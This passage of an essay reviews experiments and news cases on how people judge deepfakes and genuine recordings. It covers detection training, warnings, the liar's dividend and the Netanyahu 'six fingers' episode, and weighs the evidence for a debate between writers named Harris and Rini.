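| American adults, feedback only | 60% | 16% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Analysts before training | 78% | 36% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Analysts after training | 86% | 33% | 1.5 | −0.3 |

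The illustrated tips raised hits by 13 points, but false alarms also rose by 4, so c moved a little more than d′. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test doesn't establish this. They tested whether accuracy on real pictures had changed by less than 5 points in either direction, and the result was inconclusive. For the illustrated tips, a loss of as much as 9 points was still possible.

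As with detection software, even a small rise in false alarms matters when most pictures are genuine. If 10 pictures in 1,000 are fake, the illustrated tips would help a viewer catch about one more fake, but would also lead her to reject about 40 more genuine pictures. The analysts' training would also help her catch about one more fake, but she would reject about 30 fewer genuine pictures.

The analysts' results are therefore more favorable to Harris, though less so than Kamali and colleagues suggest. They credit the training with a gain of 14 points on genuine photographs. Half the analysts judged one set of pictures before the talk and another after it, while the other half judged the sets in the opposite order. The 14 points come from subtracting one half's improvement from the other's. Both halves had the training, so the subtraction cancels its effect and leaves mainly the difference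 in difficulty between the two sets. Comparing the same pictures before and after the talk, using the paper's own estimates, gives the smaller gains in the table, about 8 points on fakes and 3 on genuine photographs. These gains are consistent with a separate analysis in the paper, in which d′ rose by 0.36, an increase unlikely to be due to chance, and c fell by 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

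Other training has made people less accurate on genuine pictures. Kamali and colleagues describe lessons by Chen and others that raised people's accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Several other courses on faces had the same side effect. The analysts' talk may have done better because it included seven flawed but genuine photographs, although nobody has tested the talk without them.

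Feedback alone seems to be the worst option. In the American experiment it changed neither hits nor false alarms. Jenkins and colleagues report a study at Swansea University in which people who received feedback became more suspicious of later videos than a control group, but no more accurate and no better at judging their own accuracy. One version of the feedback also made them slightly less confident. Jenkins and colleagues give no sample size or effect size, so the rise in suspicion may have been small. Still, it makes sense that people who learn only that they are often fooled would become more suspicious without knowing which videos to doubt.

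People may soon lose what they learn. Two weeks after the American lessons, the group that had seen illustrated tips caught 68% of fakes and the control group 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. By then about a third of the participants had dropped out, which made a small lasting effect harder to detect.

None of these lessons taught people to judge a recording by its source, which is what Harris recommends. The closest evidence is about written news, and it is mixed. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which included advice on checking sources. The tips improved Americans' ability to separate true from false headlines by about 26%, but the gain faded, and the tips did nothing for people who seldom used social media. They also cite Aslett and others, who found that searching online to check a false story can make people more inclined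 to believe it, perhaps because they mostly find other pages that repeat it.

### Warnings about a particular video

People are often influenced by a video even after being warned that it is fake, which suggests that awareness of fakes doesn't make them distrust everything. In September 2024 *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* tested 223 people with either a real or a deepfake video about a woman called Amelia Palmer, who was supposed to have done something wrong. Without a warning, 50 of the 60 who saw the real version thought her guilty, as did 49 of the 56 who saw the deepfake. Among those warned specifically that the deepfake was fake, 28 of 50 still thought her guilty.

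The warning affected how guilty people thought she was, accounting for about 6% of the variation. But more than half of those who had good reason to ignore the video still relied on it. This seems to justify Harris's worry about associations that survive disbelief, although some participants may not have believed the warning.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* comes closer to testing whether people weigh sources. The researchers showed almost 1,000 people a deepfake involving an alleged witness. Some read a warning first, and the researchers varied how credible the witness appeared. The warning had a large effect on how fake people thought the video was, explaining about 18% of the variation, while the witness's credibility had no effect. When participants rated how reliable the information was, the warning and the witness's credibility each explained about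 6% of the variation. So people judged whether AI had made the video separately from whether they could rely on the person in it, as Harris would want.

The warning lowered reliability ratings more when the witness seemed credible, which narrowed the gap between good and bad sources. If awareness of fakes made people distrust everything, that gap would disappear. The video was fake, so the participants were right to rate it lower. The experiment varied only the warning and the witness, so it cannot show whether a false warning about a genuine video would narrow the gap as much.

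### The liar's dividend

People sometimes deliberately dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by doing this. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which deals with the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who is confronted with a video of himself giving an unlawful order and claims that someone cloned his voice. He can benefit even if he doesn't persuade the judges, presumably because the prosecution has to spend time and money answering him.

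A politician who makes the same excuse needs it to work on voters. Schiff and colleagues tested whether it does in five online experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real episode in which one of four former politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, and in two experiments some watched the video instead. The politician then either said nothing or called the story false in a reply the researchers had written. Some replies stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. Others blamed political opponents and called on supporters to stand firm. The table gives the effects on support for the politician in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 is modest but useful in a close election.

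| Evidence of the scandal | Claim of fakery compared with | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | Silence | +0.17 (uncertainty), +0.21 (rallying) |
| Written report | Apology | +0.10 |
| Written report | Plain denial | +0.06, which could be chance |
| Video | Silence | No clear effect in three tests, +0.14 in the fourth |

The excuse worked against written reports, and it won over some of the politician's opponents as well as his own side. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support him fell from 44% to about 33%. The excuse mostly failed against video, except for a reply that blamed opponents, used shortly after the November 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high and more people had heard of deepfakes than in 2021.

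The comparison with a plain denial matters most for Rini's argument. Politicians could always deny a story, and claiming misinformation did not work clearly better than saying "I never said that". So the experiment doesn't show that fakes have given liars a better way to deny a story, although a plain denial may itself work better now than it did before people worried about fakes. Claiming misinformation also didn't reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing. In one experiment, the gain in support disappeared when a fact-check rejected the politician's claim.

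Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was as safe as this suggested, partly because many of the Americans had found the videos somewhat familiar, and familiar claims seem truer. In early 2024 they therefore showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine clips of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas and Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk, then had them read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

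On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.4 after falsely claiming that the video was a deepfake and 3.0 after apologising. Comey's scores were 4.1 and 3.0. The difference is about one standard deviation, far larger than any effect in the American experiments. People who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video.

Much of the gap may come from the apology, because a politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that he was. The experiment had no group in which the politician kept silent, so it shows that lying worked better than confessing but not whether it worked better than saying nothing. According to the paper's own analysis, only about a sixth of the benefit of lying came from people believing the video was fake. On average, people who read Comey's denial ended up undecided, near the middle of the scale.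 They did not lose trust in the media in general, although those who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less.

The participants' doubts look more like misplaced trust in the politician than general distrust. Courts give almost no weight to a bare denial like the politician's, yet the participants believed it to some extent. They had little else to go on, since the clip came from an unnamed account and no newsroom had vouched for it. Harris could say that they were right to be unsure of the clip, but not that the denial was a good reason to be.

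### Genuine videos that people took for AI

Outside the laboratory, people often call genuine footage a deepfake. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, in which the most common misinformation about deepfakes was the claim that real media was fake.

Powerful people also dismiss recordings as fake. In late August 2025, a video spread online of someone apparently throwing a bag out of an upstairs window at the White House. On 2 September an official gave TIME a statement implying that the video was real and showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance". Hours later, Trump said it was probably AI (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). ABC News asked the White House to explain the discrepancy and consulted Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media, who thought an AI fake unlikely. Trump also said that people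 "blame AI" to cover up bad things (Smith, 2025, *Trump says the video of garbage bags*).

The statement from Trump's own staff did the most to settle the matter, because they knew what was happening in the building and had confirmed the video before anyone needed an excuse. Farid's opinion supported them. Trump could have gained almost nothing from the denial, since little was at stake, but he faced no visible consequences for it.

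*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) traces the public's doubts about a video press conference that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave on 12 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. A blurred still seemed to show six fingers on his right hand, and people concluded that AI had made the video. Iranian media were claiming at the time that a missile had killed him. On 13 March Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, confirmed the six fingers and called them a classic sign of AI.

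Fact-checkers settled the question easily. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, compared the still with the full recording from the government's press office. The recording shows five fingers on each hand, and the apparent sixth was a shadow on the side of Netanyahu's palm. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, also consulted the live broadcast and reports of his remarks by Reuters, Bloomberg, Al Jazeera and *The New York Times*.

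None of this satisfied the doubters, so Netanyahu released another video. Winston (2026), in *Why Netanyahu released a 'proof of life' video*, describes a clip from a coffee shop in which Netanyahu asks the person filming to count his fingers. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* (2026) reports that Grok labelled this clip AI-generated as well, which set off more speculation. By Chowdhury's account, people believed Netanyahu less as he produced more evidence.

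More videos did not help because a doubter would have expected them whether Netanyahu was alive or the government was hiding his death. Suppose the doubter thinks the government would release such a clip with probability 0.9 if Netanyahu were alive and 0.8 if he were dead and it wanted to hide the fact. The clip then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it barely raises the odds that he is alive. Further clips from the same office are not independent evidence, so they add almost nothing. Only evidence the office did not control, such as a meeting with foreign reporters the doubter trusted, could have changed the doubter's mind much.

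The doubters looked closely at the picture and applied the best-known tip for spotting AI images, that the hands often have extra fingers. The lessons that Geissler and colleagues tested include the same tip, but the analysts' training warned against relying too much on any single clue, as the doubters did. The doubters also used Grok as a detector, with the result Harris predicts when people rely on software whose errors they cannot see.

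Some suspicion of Israeli sources was also reasonable. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) recalls that the lab's researchers had found an Israeli-backed campaign the previous autumn that used AI-made videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Citizen Lab researcher Alberto Fittarelli said that the case "shows that the risk cuts both ways", and that not everyone has the means to verify everything. If viewers judge recordings by their source, a government connected with fakes should expect people to doubt its genuine videos too. But that suspicion was a reason to look for independent reports, and the doubters passed over the ones that existed.

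### How far this evidence reaches

Nearly all the experiments lasted a few minutes. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, collected in April 2024, and found that all of them took their last measurements immediately after people saw the material. They mention the possibility of a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget why they had dismissed it. If this happens with deepfakes, people could forget a warning but still remember the video. Among the deepfake experiments described here, only the American training experiment went back to its participants, and it found that their skill had faded.

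The fakes were also cruder than today's. The American lessons used pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and the analysts learned to notice waxy skin and garbled lettering. As generators stop making such errors, the gains in d′ will probably shrink. The suspicion people acquired along with the skill has no similar reason to fade, so the balance between the two may be worse now than these experiments suggest.

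People in the experiments also knew they were looking for fakes, and many of the pictures were fake. In the American study, two-thirds were fake, so a strong tendency to answer "fake" would have been good judgement. A study that mixed one fake into a hundred genuine clips, labelled with the names of real outlets, would come much closer to testing the question that divides Harris and Rini. It could measure whether suspicion of anonymous accounts spreads to newspapers.

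Cavedon-Taylor argues that the chaos Rini predicted should have shown up in elections by now but hasn't. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination used AI pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a health official whom many Republicans disliked, and Trump won the nomination anyway. Cavedon-Taylor also cites an analysis of such attempts in ten other countries that year, which found little effect on the results. This is good evidence that fakes were not deciding elections, but it would be much harder to detect from election results whether voters had stopped believing genuine recordings.

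Most of the participants lived in the United States, Britain or Germany. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* provides some evidence from Sudan, based on public comments instead of an experiment. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould tweeted a recording in which the head of Sudan's army, General al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. The Sudanese outlet Beam Reports found that AI had generated it. Most commenters rejected the tweet, mostly because it clashed with their politics, and only about 10% of the comments mentioned AI. Some commenters believed the recording but explained it in a way that suited their side.

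These commenters were selective, and they were right to reject the tweet. But they would presumably have rejected a genuine recording of the same order for the same reasons. Ching and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a deepfake on YouTube more authentic when the channel that posted it had more followers. Follower counts are also a poor guide, because anyone can buy followers.
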